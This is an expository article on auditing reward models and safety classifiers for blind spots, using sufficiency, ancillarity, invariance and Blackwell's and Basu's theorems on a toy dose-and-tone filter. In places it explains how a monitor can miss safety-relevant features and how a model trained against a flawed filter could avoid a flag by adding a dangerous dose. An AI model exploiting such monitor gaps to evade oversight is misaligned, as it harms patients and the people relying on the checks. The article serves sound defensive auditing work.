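# Auditing what reward models and safety classifiers are blind to

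## Reward models, safety classifiers and the statistics behind the audit

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score, which should be higher for better responses. A safety classifier reads a prompt or a response and labels it harmful or acceptable, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Developers of large language models use reward models to train other models, and safety classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. (A safety classifier is one kind of monitor, the broader name for any system that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or reasoning and decides whether to raise a flag.)

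Reward models and safety classifiers reduce a response that can run to thousands of words to a single score, so most of the information in the text is lost. Much of it should be, since a harm score should not change because the writer chose one synonym over another. But when information relevant to safety is lost, no decision based on the score can take it into account. An audit for blind spots looks for these losses. Sufficiency and ancillarity, two statistical ideas from the 1920s, help state exactly what the audit is looking for.

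### How a reward model gets its score, and what the score is for

Training usually starts from comparisons. Human annotators, or another AI system, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model has to turn a pile of such choices into a score for each response, and the standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, a statistical method for testing reward models, write it as follows, with R_A and R_B for the scores of responses A and B:

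P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = σ(R_A − R_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that an annotator prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1 point, and 95% if A leads by 3 points.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the formula gives high probability to the choices the annotators made. The penalty for each pair is −ln σ(R_chosen − R_rejected). It is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 points and about 3.05 when the rejected one does, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong affect the parameters most. In the most common design, the reward model is a language model with one extra layer that outputs the score. Other designs use a language model's probability of generating a preference label as the score.

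The formula uses only the difference between two scores, which can leave a reward model with blind spots. Suppose that the two responses in every training pair recommend the same dose of a drug, and that the dose raises or lowers a response's score by a fixed amount. That amount cancels in the subtraction, so the comparisons don't constrain it, and the reward model can treat a lethal dose and a safe one alike without being penalized in training.

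Once the reward model exists, its score replaces the annotators' judgments. The model being trained writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the model being trained to raise its average score. Zang and colleagues describe the objective as finding the distribution over responses that maximizes the expected score. (Practical systems usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.) Two responses with the same score are interchangeable under this objective, however much they differ in other ways, so a blind spot in the score can become a fault in the model trained on it.

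### From a score to a flag

A safety classifier needs one more step, since someone has to act on its output. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every text whose score exceeds it. Suppose a team tries this on 1,000 responses, of which human reviewers have judged 100 harmful, and gets these counts:

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
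| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 responses on which the classifier's label matches the reviewers', here 93.5%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that never flags anything would reach 90% on the same data. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two classes. Here those are 80% on the harmful responses and 95% on the acceptable ones, which gives 87.5%, compared with 50% for the classifier that never flags anything.

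Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and lets more false alarms through. The threshold also discards information, because a response just over it gets the same flag as one far over it. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to study the score or the flag.

### Four symbols and three ideas about chance

The rest of the analysis uses four letters. X is the input, everything the audited model receives. T is the score or flag that the model computes from X. S is the safety variable, the fact that the score should track. V is a feature, a property of the input that an auditor can name and vary. In the running example, X is a patient's question together with a chatbot's answer, T is a harm score such as 2.3, S is whether following the answer would hurt the patient, and V is whether the dose in the answer is dangerous.

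Two quantities A and B are independent, written A ⊥⊥ B, if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. For example, if you toss two fair coins separately and see the first land heads, the second still has a 50% chance of heads.

Conditional independence is independence once a third quantity is known. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and someone draws one at random and tosses it twice. Before any toss, the chance of heads on the second is 75%. After a first toss of heads it rises to about 83%, since heads is evidence for the two-headed coin, so the tosses are not independent. But someone who knows which coin it is learns nothing about the second toss from the first. The tosses are therefore independent given the coin, written A ⊥⊥ B | C, where A is the second toss, B is the first and C is the coin. Constantinou and Dawid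 (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, explain such statements as claims of irrelevance, meaning that once C is known, further information about B does not affect the uncertainty about A.

A quantity that is uninformative alone can also be decisive in combination with another. If two fair coins are tossed separately and C records only whether they match, the coins are independent, yet anyone who knows C can work out the second from the first. An auditor therefore cannot dismiss a feature just because it shows no connection with harm on its own.

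Mutual information puts a size on these relations. The unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. Mutual information is 0 for two separate fair coins. If B reports how coin A landed, it is 1 bit when the report is always right and 0.53 bits when the report is right 90% of the time. The conditional version, I(A; B | C), is the average information B adds about A once C is known, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. For the two tosses from the bag, the mutual information is about 0.07 bits before anyone looks at the coin and 0 afterwards. For the matching coins, conditioning raises it from 0 to 1 bit.

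### Sufficiency and ancillarity in their first setting

Both ideas come from the British statistician Ronald Fisher. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) described the job of statistics as the reduction of data, which means replacing a mass of figures too large for anyone to take in with a few quantities that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. A statistic is any quantity computed from the data. Fisher's criterion of sufficiency requires that a statistic "summarise the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". Once the value of a sufficient statistic is known, the distribution of any other statistic from the same sample no longer depends on the unknown number that the statistician wants to estimate.

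For example, if a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, any particular sequence of 10 tosses with 7 heads has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. There are 120 such sequences, so the probability of getting 7 heads in some order is 120 × θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels θ, so given 7 heads, each sequence has probability 1/120 whatever the coin's bias. The count of heads is therefore sufficient for θ, meaning that the order of the tosses adds no information about θ once the count is known.

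Now suppose that a clerk writes down only whether more than half the tosses were heads. Six heads and ten heads produce the same entry. This note is not sufficient, because the full record would still help to distinguish a slightly biased coin from one with two heads. Applying a threshold to a score discards information in the same way.

Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the question and on assumptions about how the data arose. If the coin wears down during the tossing and its bias drifts, the order of the tosses matters and the count is no longer sufficient. Fisher similarly noted that what counts as relevant changes when the investigator wants to know only one of several unknown quantities.

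A statistic can also pass the common-sense test of giving the right value on a whole population and still waste data. Two formulas for the spread of a normal distribution pass this test, one based on absolute deviations from the mean and the other on squared deviations. Fisher reported that many people who did such calculations used the first formula for that reason. It needs about 14% more observations to match the precision of the second.

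Later processing cannot recover the lost information. Fisher (1935) observed in *The Logic of Inductive Inference* that reversible changes, such as translating the data into a foreign language or rewriting them in code, lose no information, while an irreversible calculation may lose some and can never gain any. Likewise, a score T that a model computes from the input X alone can contain no more information about S than X does.

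A statistic is ancillary if its distribution is the same for every value of the unknown number θ. Suppose θ is a coin's bias, and an unrelated lottery decides whether an experimenter tosses the coin 10 times or 1,000 times. The lottery's probabilities don't depend on θ, so the sample size is ancillary, and knowing only the sample size tells you nothing about the coin's bias.

The sample size still matters once the results are known. A result of 70% heads has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with 10 tosses and about 1.4 with 1,000. This is why Fisher cared about ancillary statistics, which by themselves carry no information about the unknown number but show how good an estimate of it is. *Ancillarity*, a survey by Lehmann and Scholz, gives an example in which a coin toss decides which of two workers carries out an experiment. The choice of worker reveals nothing about the quantity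 under study, but if one worker is much more careful than the other, a reader would want to know who did the experiment.

Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, brought the two ideas into one notation by treating both as statements about irrelevance. With X for the full data, T for a statistic and θ for the unknown number, they become:

- T is sufficient for θ: X ⊥⊥ θ | T
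- T is ancillary for θ: T ⊥⊥ θ

In the original setting, the ordinary definition of independence does not cover these lines, because θ is a fixed unknown and not the outcome of a chance process. Constantinou and Dawid developed an extended definition that does, and Chen (2026) works through another in *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus*. An audit mostly avoids this problem because it deals with many texts, some harmful and some not, some with a dangerous dose and some without, so S and V vary from text to text and have ordinary probabilities. S can therefore replace θ in the line for sufficiency, and V can replace it in the line for ancillarity.

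### Why a good benchmark result can hide a blind spot

Developers mostly judge reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with known right answers. Zang and colleagues object that this measures performance only on those examples, and that a reward model can do very well on a clean test set but falter when users make typos or add irrelevant details, or when the responses come in another format or language. Accuracy also ignores how far ahead a reward model scores the better response. A lead of 3 points and a lead of 0.1 both count as correct, though the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first a confidence of 95% and the second 52%.

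A more basic problem is that a benchmark can't reveal a blind spot for something that never varies in it, however many examples of the same kind are added. For example, a benchmark might contain 1,000 medical answers in which every dose is safe and the harmful answers are harmful for other reasons, such as telling a patient to stop a necessary treatment. Suppose two classifiers compute the same thing, except that one raises its score sharply for a dangerous dose and the other ignores doses. They give identical scores on all 1,000 answers, so they also have the same recall, precision, balanced accuracy and any other figure calculated from those scores. Because every dose is safe, V is constant on this benchmark. It therefore has no uncertainty, and its mutual information with the score is zero for both classifiers.

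Paired benchmarks can fail in the same way even when doses vary widely across prompts. If the two responses to each prompt always contain the same dose, a reward model can pick the right response without preferring safer doses.

A few examples with the feature do little to reveal a blind spot, because they barely change overall accuracy. If 5 of the 1,000 answers are harmful only because of the dose, a classifier that misses all five and gets everything else right is still 99.5% accurate.

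## Defining a blind spot with sufficiency and ancillarity

The benchmark of 1,000 medical answers could not expose a filter that ignores doses, because every dose in it was safe. Suppose an auditor adds answers with dangerous doses and compares the filter's scores on the two groups. The dose V takes the place of Fisher's unknown parameter θ, and the score T is the statistic. If T has the same distribution in both groups, it is ancillary for the dose, and the score alone gives no information about whether an answer's dose was safe or dangerous.

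That isn't a fault in itself. A good filter is also ancillary for whether the writer used British or American spelling. It becomes a fault when the dose holds information about harm that the score lacks. A feature V is therefore a blind spot of the score T, with respect to the safety variable S, if two conditions hold:

- T ⊥⊥ V: the score is ancillary for the feature.
- S and V are dependent given T: someone who already has the score could predict harm better by also learning the feature.

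The auditor can check the first condition with scores alone, while the second also requires harm labels.

Ancillarity requires no assumption about how common dangerous doses are. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (Forré, 2021) treats the parameter as an input that someone sets, so a statistic is ancillary only if it has the same distribution at every setting. Inventing a distribution for the parameter would turn a claim about every value into a claim about a mixture. Avoiding that assumption suits an audit because the auditor chooses the share of dangerous doses in the test set, which may have little relation to the share that patients encounter.

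If the score is ancillary for the dose, and dangerous doses go with harm, the second condition follows automatically. The chain rule for mutual information gives, whenever I(T; V) = 0,

I(S; V | T) = I(S; V) + I(V; T | S) ≥ I(S; V)

So the dose is at least as informative about harm to someone who has the score as to someone who has no other information. But a feature can be useless alone and still be a blind spot, as with the matching coins. For example, the size of a dose may not predict harm by itself, yet determine whether there is harm when combined with a score that reflects only whether the patient is a child or an adult.

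### A filter that reads only tone

Suppose the dose V in a medical answer is either dangerous or safe, and the tone A is either alarming or calm. The two are independent, and each value has probability 1/2. An answer is harmful if its dose is dangerous, its tone is alarming, or both, since an alarming answer may lead a patient to stop a treatment they need. A filter flags an answer exactly when its tone is alarming. The table also includes a second filter, discussed below. Each row covers a quarter of the answers.

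| Dose | Tone | Harmful? | Tone filter | Xor filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Calm | No | Passes | Passes |
| Dangerous | Calm | Yes | Passes | Flags |
| Safe | Alarming | Yes | Flags | Flags |
| Dangerous | Alarming | Yes | Flags | Passes |

Everything the tone filter flags is harmful, so its precision is 100%. It flags two of the three harmful rows, a recall of two thirds. Its accuracy is 75%, the same as that of a filter that flags everything. The tone filter flags half of the answers with dangerous doses and half of those with safe doses, so it is ancillary for V.

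Before anyone sees the flag, the uncertainty about S is 0.811 bits, the entropy of a 75/25 split. No uncertainty remains if an answer is flagged. If it isn't flagged, harm is as likely as not, so 1 bit remains. Half the answers are flagged, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and I(S; T) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

The full text determines whether the answer is harmful, so it contains all 0.811 bits of information about harmfulness. The tone filter captures 0.311 bits, so the missing information, I(S; X | T), is 0.5 bits. All of it is about the dose, because among calm answers the dose alone determines whether the answer is harmful. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019) uses a standard lemma that a function of the input is sufficient for a label exactly when it has as much information about the label as any function of the input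 can have. The tone filter falls 0.5 bits short of that maximum, so it is not sufficient.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a monitor by the groups of inputs it cannot tell apart, and proves that the monitor's flag must be the same for every input in a group. The tone filter has two groups, calm and alarming. Every answer in the alarming group is harmful, so treating them alike loses no information relevant to a decision about harm. All of the lost information comes from the calm group, which contains both harmful and harmless answers.

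The size of the loss depends on the audit distribution. If only 1% of answers had dangerous doses, still independently of tone, the same tone filter would be 99.5% accurate and the missing information would fall to about 0.04 bits, even though the filter would still be ancillary for the dose.

The choice between score and flag matters here too. If a dangerous dose raises a harm score from 0.2 to 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the score changes but the flag doesn't, so the dose can be a blind spot of the flag without being one of the score.

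### Ancillarity is weaker than ignoring the feature

The second filter in the table computes T = V xor A, where xor is short for "exclusive or". It flags an answer that has exactly one of the two problems.

It has the same precision, recall, accuracy, I(S; T) and missing information as the tone filter, and once again all of the missing information is about the dose. It flags half the answers with dangerous doses and half of those with safe ones. Both conditions for a blind spot hold. Yet editing the dose in any answer, while leaving the tone alone, always flips the flag.

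The tone filter has a stronger property, invariance, which means that changing V in any input, with all else fixed, leaves the score unchanged. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the same xor of two fair coins to distinguish the two properties. They also prove that no set of independence conditions alone limits how often changing the feature changes the output.

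The overall flag rate limits how many answers can gain or lose a flag. If a filter flags 10% of answers at both settings of the dose, every flag that an edit removes must be offset by one it adds elsewhere, so at most 20% of answers can gain or lose a flag. This agrees with the range that Fawkes and Evans derive for binary variables. At a flag rate of 50%, the share could be anything from none to all.

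Fawkes and Evans add that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the relevant independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, which roughly means that a model picked at random would almost never be invariant. This doesn't show that invariance is rare in practice, because nobody picks filters at random. For example, a filter that never reads doses is invariant to them.

The difference matters most in training. A model trained to avoid the tone filter's flags gains nothing by changing a dose. With the xor filter, it could avoid a flag on an alarming answer by adding a dangerous dose. That is arguably worse than a blind spot, and comparing flag rates would not distinguish the two filters.

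Ancillarity can also fail when the filter ignores the feature. Suppose 90% of answers with dangerous doses sound alarming, compared with 10% of the others. The tone filter now flags 90% of the dangerous doses and 10% of the safe ones, so it is no longer ancillary for the dose, even though it still responds only to tone. Tone is acting as a proxy for dose, so the protection lasts only as long as dangerous answers sound alarming. Fawkes and Evans show that invariance does imply independence once the analysis adjusts for suitable other variables, which in this example means adjusting for tone.

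The first condition works best when the dose varies independently of the rest of the text. A difference in scores then proves that the filter responds to the dose, but equal distributions aren't enough to prove that it ignores the dose. To show that invariance, the auditor needs to compare individual texts with their own edited versions.

### What a score can keep if it ignores a feature

Some scores ignore a feature but discard other information too. A filter that never flags anything is invariant to the dose, but also to tone and everything else. To measure the loss caused by the blind spot itself, an auditor needs to know the most information a score could keep while ignoring the dose. Statisticians call a quantity that keeps this much a maximal invariant.

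*E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime-Valid Testing* (Pérez-Ortiz, Lardy and colleagues, 2022) defines a maximal invariant using a group of transformations, which is a collection of changes that can be combined and undone. A function m is invariant if m(gx) = m(x) for every input x and every transformation g. An invariant function is maximal if two inputs get the same value only when some transformation turns one into the other.

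The running example is a change of units. Multiplying every measurement in a sample by the same positive number changes the measurements but not their ratios. Dividing each measurement by the absolute value of the first therefore gives a maximal invariant. Leaving out the last ratio still gives an invariant, but not a maximal one, because it discards information that a change of units preserves.

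In the medical example, the only transformation besides leaving the answer unchanged swaps a safe dose for a dangerous one or the reverse. The swap connects the two calm rows of the table, and likewise the two alarming rows. Tone is the same within each pair and differs between the pairs, so it is a maximal invariant. Any score that does not depend on the dose must therefore be a function of tone, and it can contain at most 0.311 bits of information about harm. The tone filter already reaches that maximum, so retraining it cannot recover any of the missing 0.5 bits unless the retrained filter uses the dose.

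Ignoring a feature doesn't always make a model worse. In *Visual Representations*, Soatto and Chiuso (2014) dispute the common belief that invariance must reduce a system's power to discriminate. Their example is an image averaged over all its rotations, which leaves a pattern of concentric circles. The original can't be reconstructed from this pattern, but the pattern may still hold everything needed to classify the image. In their terms, it can be a sufficient invariant without being a maximal one. Similarly, a harm filter that ignores spelling may still keep everything it needs to detect harm. Ignoring a feature is a problem only when S still depends on it given the rest of the text.

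Sufficiency and invariance are both ways of reducing data, and in classical problems they can be applied in either order. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recall a result by Charles Stein that the likelihood ratio used for testing is the same whether a statistician takes a maximal invariant of the raw data or of a sufficient statistic.

Berk (1972), in *A Note on Sufficiency and Invariance*, asks when the sufficient part of the data is independent of the invariant part. For example, in a sample from a normal distribution with known spread and unknown centre, the sample mean is sufficient for the centre. The differences between observations are invariant because they don't change when the same amount is added to every observation. Berk assumes that the two parts have essentially nothing in common and together determine the original data. Under these conditions, they are independent exactly when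 invariance and "almost-invariance" coincide. An almost-invariant quantity may change under a transformation, but only on a set of inputs with probability zero.

Real answers don't split cleanly into dose and tone as the toy answers do. If someone changes 500 mg to 5,000 mg, a later sentence that calls the dose "the usual amount" becomes false. Berk's theorem is therefore of little direct use for auditing text. His distinction between invariance and almost-invariance is still a useful warning, because inputs with probability zero in the audit distribution may turn up every day in use.

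### When one number is enough

For a yes-or-no safety variable S, a single number can be sufficient for a long text. That number is the posterior probability of harm, P(S = 1 | X), which is the probability that an answer is harmful given everything in it. If someone knows that this probability is 30% for an answer, reading the answer tells them nothing more about S. This is sufficiency in the Bayesian form that Soatto and Chiuso use, where the statistic and the full data give the same posterior.

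Any strictly increasing function of the posterior is also sufficient, so an ideal harm score can range from 0 to 1 or over all real numbers. A flag usually can't be sufficient, because it merges many levels of risk. In the toy example, the text fully determines the harm label, so the posterior is always 0 or 1 and a flag for "dangerous dose or alarming tone" would be sufficient.

When there are several kinds of harm, a harm score can be sufficient for whether an answer is harmful and still leave out which kind of harm it is. Suppose two answers each have a 50% chance of being harmful, one because it may contain the wrong dose and the other because it may reveal a patient's identity. Both get a score of 0.5, although the first should go to a pharmacist and the second to a privacy officer.

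With K mutually exclusive outcomes, the posterior consists of K probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves K − 1 free numbers. With three outcomes there are two, and no continuous function can turn a two-dimensional range of probabilities into one number without giving some different combinations the same value. (A mathematician could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. But a higher value would then no longer mean a more harmful answer, and a threshold on it would be useless.)

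Suppose the operator in the toy example wants to know which problems are present, so that S is now the pair of dose and tone, which takes 2 bits to specify. The ideal flag for "either problem", which was sufficient for the yes-or-no question, supplies 0.811 bits. The other 1.189 bits are missing because a raised flag leaves three equally likely possibilities.

Calibration doesn't solve this, or even guarantee sufficiency for a single yes-or-no question. A score is calibrated if, among the answers that receive a score of 0.7, 70% are harmful, and likewise for every other value. This constrains only the average risk among answers with the same score, while sufficiency requires all of those answers to have the same risk. Suppose the tone filter reports a probability of harm of 1 for alarming answers and 0.5 for calm ones. These scores are calibrated, but 0.5 bits of information are still missing.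 Reporting 0.75 for every answer would also be calibrated, but the score would contain no information.

### A sufficient score costs no decision-maker anything

David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s explains why sufficiency is useful. Suppose two signals carry information about S. The second is a garbling of the first if someone with the first could produce the second by adding noise in a way that doesn't depend on S. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when every decision-maker, with any prior beliefs and any loss function, can do at least as well with the first signal as with the second.

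A score is always a garbling of the text, since a computer produces it from the text. If the score is sufficient, the text is also a garbling of the score. Someone who has only the score can randomly pick a text from those with that score, using the right probabilities, and the result will be related to S just as the original text was. Forré derives this link between sufficiency and Blackwell's order and notes that the same sampling procedure must work for every value of the parameter. So for any decision about S, someone with a sufficient score can do as well as someone with the text.

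Relying on the tone filter's flag alone increases the operator's average loss. Suppose releasing a harmful answer incurs a loss of 10 and blocking a harmless one incurs a loss of 1. An operator who sees the full text makes no mistakes, so the loss is 0. With only the flag, the best policy is to block the calm answers too. A quarter of all answers are harmless, so blocking them produces an average loss of 0.25 per answer.

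Insufficiency doesn't hurt every user of a score, though. If a score gives the same value to answers with a 10% risk of harm and answers with a 40% risk, this doesn't affect an operator who blocks everything above 5%, because both groups should be blocked anyway. It matters a lot to an operator who blocks only above 25% and needs to tell the two groups apart. Demanding sufficiency makes sense when many people will use a score for purposes that its developers can't foresee, but it may be stricter than necessary for a single known decision.

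It can also be less than they need. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for estimates that guide interventions on AI models, reports that a perfect classifier can still allocate a safety budget poorly. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the guarantee covers decisions about S, and a budget might depend on how severe each harm is, which a yes-or-no S leaves out.

Blackwell's order also doesn't show which feature a filter ignores, and this limit matters more for finding blind spots. The tone filter and the xor filter both flag two thirds of harmful answers and no harmless ones, as would a filter that read only doses. All three are equivalent as signals about harm, so a decision-maker who sees only the flag should be indifferent between them. Yet the tone filter ignores doses, the dose filter ignores tone, and the xor filter reacts to both. Sufficiency captures how much information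 about harm a score has lost, but an auditor needs V to find out which feature the loss concerns.

### Basu's theorem rarely applies

There is a famous theorem that connects sufficiency with ancillarity, so it would be odd not to try it. In 1955 Debabrata Basu proved that if a sufficient statistic is also "complete", it is independent of every ancillary statistic. (A slightly weaker condition, bounded completeness, is enough.)

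In an audit, S takes the role of the parameter, so a feature is ancillary for S if it is equally common among harmful and harmless answers. If Basu's theorem applied, a sufficient score would be independent of every such feature. An auditor could then prove a score insufficient by finding any dependence, which would be an easy and powerful test.

The obstacle is completeness. A statistic T is complete if the only function g(T) that averages zero at every value of the parameter is the zero function. A yes-or-no S gives the parameter only two values, so g has to satisfy two equations. If the score takes three or more values, g has at least three unknowns, and two equations can't force them all to be zero. Nearly every real score takes more than two values, so nearly every real score fails to be complete.

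The test would give the wrong answer in the following case. Half of all answers are vague, and each has a 50% chance of being harmful. The other half are detailed, split equally between answers with a 10% risk and answers with a 90% risk. The posterior probability of harm is therefore 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and it is sufficient. Vagueness is ancillary for harm because vague and detailed answers are harmful equally often. But the posterior is 0.5 exactly when the answer is vague, so it completely determines the ancillary feature. Completeness fails because the function with values 1, −1 and 1 at these three posterior values averages zero among harmful answers and among harmless ones.

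*On the Nile Problem by Sir Ronald Fisher* (2013) discusses how some functions of a sufficient statistic can be ancillary when the statistic is incomplete. For an auditor, this means that a good score may respond to a feature that has no connection with harm on its own, just as the sample size in Fisher's setting affects how much to trust an estimate.

Basu also claimed the converse, that any statistic independent of a sufficient statistic is ancillary. According to *Maximal Ancillarity, Semiparametric Efficiency, and the Elimination of Nuisances* (2026), his original proof was flawed, and he repaired it in 1958 by adding a condition called connectedness. The toy example violates that condition because no text can be both harmful and harmless. A perfect flag has one value for all harmful answers and another for all harmless ones, so it is independent of the dose within each group, even though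 the dose is far from ancillary for harm.

The 2026 paper also explains that minimal sufficient statistics are unique when they exist, while maximal ancillary ones are generally not. Similarly, an auditor can't always find a single largest blind spot. The xor filter, for example, is ancillary for dose and for tone separately, but not for the two together.

*A Relativity-Based Framework for Statistical Testing* (2025) gives a result for exactly two hypotheses, which is the case when S is yes-or-no. Informally, if a test statistic is independent of some ancillary statistics, and together they suffice to rebuild the data, then no other test of the same size has greater power. This result assumes independence instead of deriving it, so it doesn't need completeness. But it is also hard to use, because a harm score and a handful of features can't rebuild a thousand-word answer.

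### Reward functions that preference data cannot tell apart

A blind spot involves one score that does not distinguish between two texts. Research on reward learning also studies a different problem, in which two reward functions fit the same data set equally well. Both are called invariance, and they are easy to confuse.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of a reward function would remain undetermined even with unlimited data. In the tasks it covers, an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. In one of the paper's models, people compare stretches of behaviour and make random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the total reward of each stretch. If people can compare stretches of any length, the data determine the reward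 of every step that is possible in the environment.

Comparing only complete runs leaves more of the reward function undetermined. Suppose we assign each state a number, called a potential, and add to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Over a complete run, these additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, every run's total reward shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes. The comparisons also don't determine the rewards of steps that no run can reach. If people never make errors, their choices carry less information about how much better one run is than another, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change those choices either.

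Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues call it tolerable for a purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result for that purpose. For example, adding potentials or rescaling rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. In some environments, even error-free comparisons can be too ambiguous because they fit reward functions with different best policies. Ambiguity about the rewards for unreachable steps is harmless only until a change in the environment makes those steps reachable.

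In the earlier example of preference pairs with equal doses, a reward model that penalizes dangerous doses and one that ignores them may fit the pairs equally well. Which one the developers get depends on other things, such as the language model they started from, so the ambiguity makes a blind spot possible but not certain. A blind spot can also occur without ambiguity, because a small reward model may fail to learn about doses even from pairs that make their importance plain. Some ambiguity has nothing to do with blind spots. For example, adding 5 points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no comparison, and the reward model still responds to everything it responded to before.

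### Where the terms are in use, and how far they go

Researchers use these ideas by name, but mostly to build systems rather than audit them. Cvitkovic and Koliander train image classifiers to keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. A fully minimal sufficient statistic is too strict a requirement for a neural network, so they require only that no further compression within a chosen family of functions would preserve sufficiency. With 40,000 training images and the larger of two networks, ordinary training reached 81.7% accuracy. Their method reached 80.6% with a mild penalty on extra information and 75.8% with a penalty ten times as strong. Their implementation also took about eight times as long.

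*Likelihood-Preserving Embeddings for Statistical Inference* (Akdemir, 2025) uses sufficiency, ancillarity and Basu's theorem together. Akdemir asks when statisticians can work from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from data, instead of the data itself. The answer depends on how much the embedding distorts likelihood ratios, which compare how well different parameter values explain the data. No compact embedding can preserve likelihood ratios for all statistical models, because one that preserved every likelihood would have to be essentially invertible. Similarly, sufficiency makes sense for a score only relative to a chosen S. Akdemir also says that an embedding that approximates a complete sufficient statistic is invariant to ancillary information, but Basu's theorem gives only independence, which can be much weaker than invariance, as the xor filter shows.

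Sufficiency and Blackwell's order have been applied in AI safety to problems other than auditing scores. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) uses statistical sufficiency to define world models, the simulated environments in which developers might test an AI agent before release. A 2026 survey, *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a 2023 Alignment Forum post that uses Blackwell's order to describe what an AI system knows.

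No published audit of a reward model appears to use sufficiency or ancillarity. The closest method is probably that of Zang and colleagues, who compute the reward model's confidence in the preferred response before and after changing an example, then run a paired test on the differences. This is closer to a test of invariance than of ancillarity, because it compares each example with its own changed version. They also make changes that shouldn't matter and treat a drop in confidence as the fault, whereas a search for blind spots needs changes that should matter and looks for cases where confidence doesn't change.

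Other work studies the same loss with different tools. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) uses a distance between probability distributions to measure how far a monitor falls short of the best balanced accuracy that its input allows. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) has a theorem on "audit-distribution insufficiency", but "insufficiency" there refers to what benchmarks can't distinguish and is unrelated to Fisher's criterion.

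Sufficiency and ancillarity together define a blind spot reasonably well, provided that the auditor supports ancillarity with evidence of invariance. They let the auditor establish that the tone filter lacks 0.5 bits of information about harm and that the dose accounts for all of it, which accuracy figures can't show. Blackwell's theorem helps explain why such a blind spot matters. Basu's theorem adds very little, although it seemed the natural way to connect the two conditions.

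The conditions are also all-or-nothing. A real reward model will usually react a little to a dangerous dose, so the dose won't strictly be a blind spot, even if the reaction is far too small to affect any decision. Forré points to a theory by Lucien Le Cam that measures how far one signal falls short of another, and leaves an approximate version of his own conditional independence to future work. For an audit, it is more practical to measure the missing information in bits, though this is hard to estimate from real text. The auditor also has to choose S and V, because the mathematics doesn't determine them. An auditor who never thinks of doses won't find this blind spot by applying the definition, and one who defines harm badly will measure the wrong thing, however precise the result.

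## Deciding which features the score should respond to

A score can work as its developers intended without responding to every feature that predicts harm. Suppose a company collects messages from two websites, and the one with more abuse also has more users who write in a particular dialect. Dialect then predicts harm in this data. A filter that used it might make fewer mistakes on the data, but it would flag harmless messages because they were written in that dialect. Most moderation policies would rule that out, even if dialect met both conditions for a blind spot.

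Blindness to a feature is a fault only if the score should respond to that feature. Before testing anything, an auditor therefore needs one list of features that must change the score and another of features that must not. For example, the score should change when an edit makes a dose dangerous, but not when it only changes the dialect.

### Turning a policy into two lists

For a harm score, the lists might begin like this:

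| Feature | Example of a change | Required effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 500 mg becomes 5,000 mg | Rises |
| Target | A threat in a story becomes a threat to a real neighbour | Rises |
| Intent | A question about preventing poisoning becomes one about poisoning someone | Rises |
| Length | The answer gains a polite closing sentence | None |
| Dialect | The same advice appears in another dialect | None |
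| Formatting | Bullet points become a paragraph | None |

Each entry assumes everything else stays the same. The direction matters because a score can respond to a feature in the wrong way, as the xor filter's score does to doses in alarming answers. The auditor should also decide how large a required change must be, for example enough to cross the threshold, and how much change to tolerate when the score should stay the same.

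If there is a written policy, the auditor can list what a person would need to know about a text to apply each rule. The score must respond to those facts and must not respond to details that could change without affecting the person's decision.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examines the policies of four moderation systems. The hate rule for Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". To apply it, a person needs to know whether the text demeans anyone, whom it demeans, and whether it does so because of such a characteristic. The presence of a particular word doesn't settle any of this. Chance and Chang conclude that someone applying the rule faithfully would not flag a reclaimed slur, meaning one that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection.

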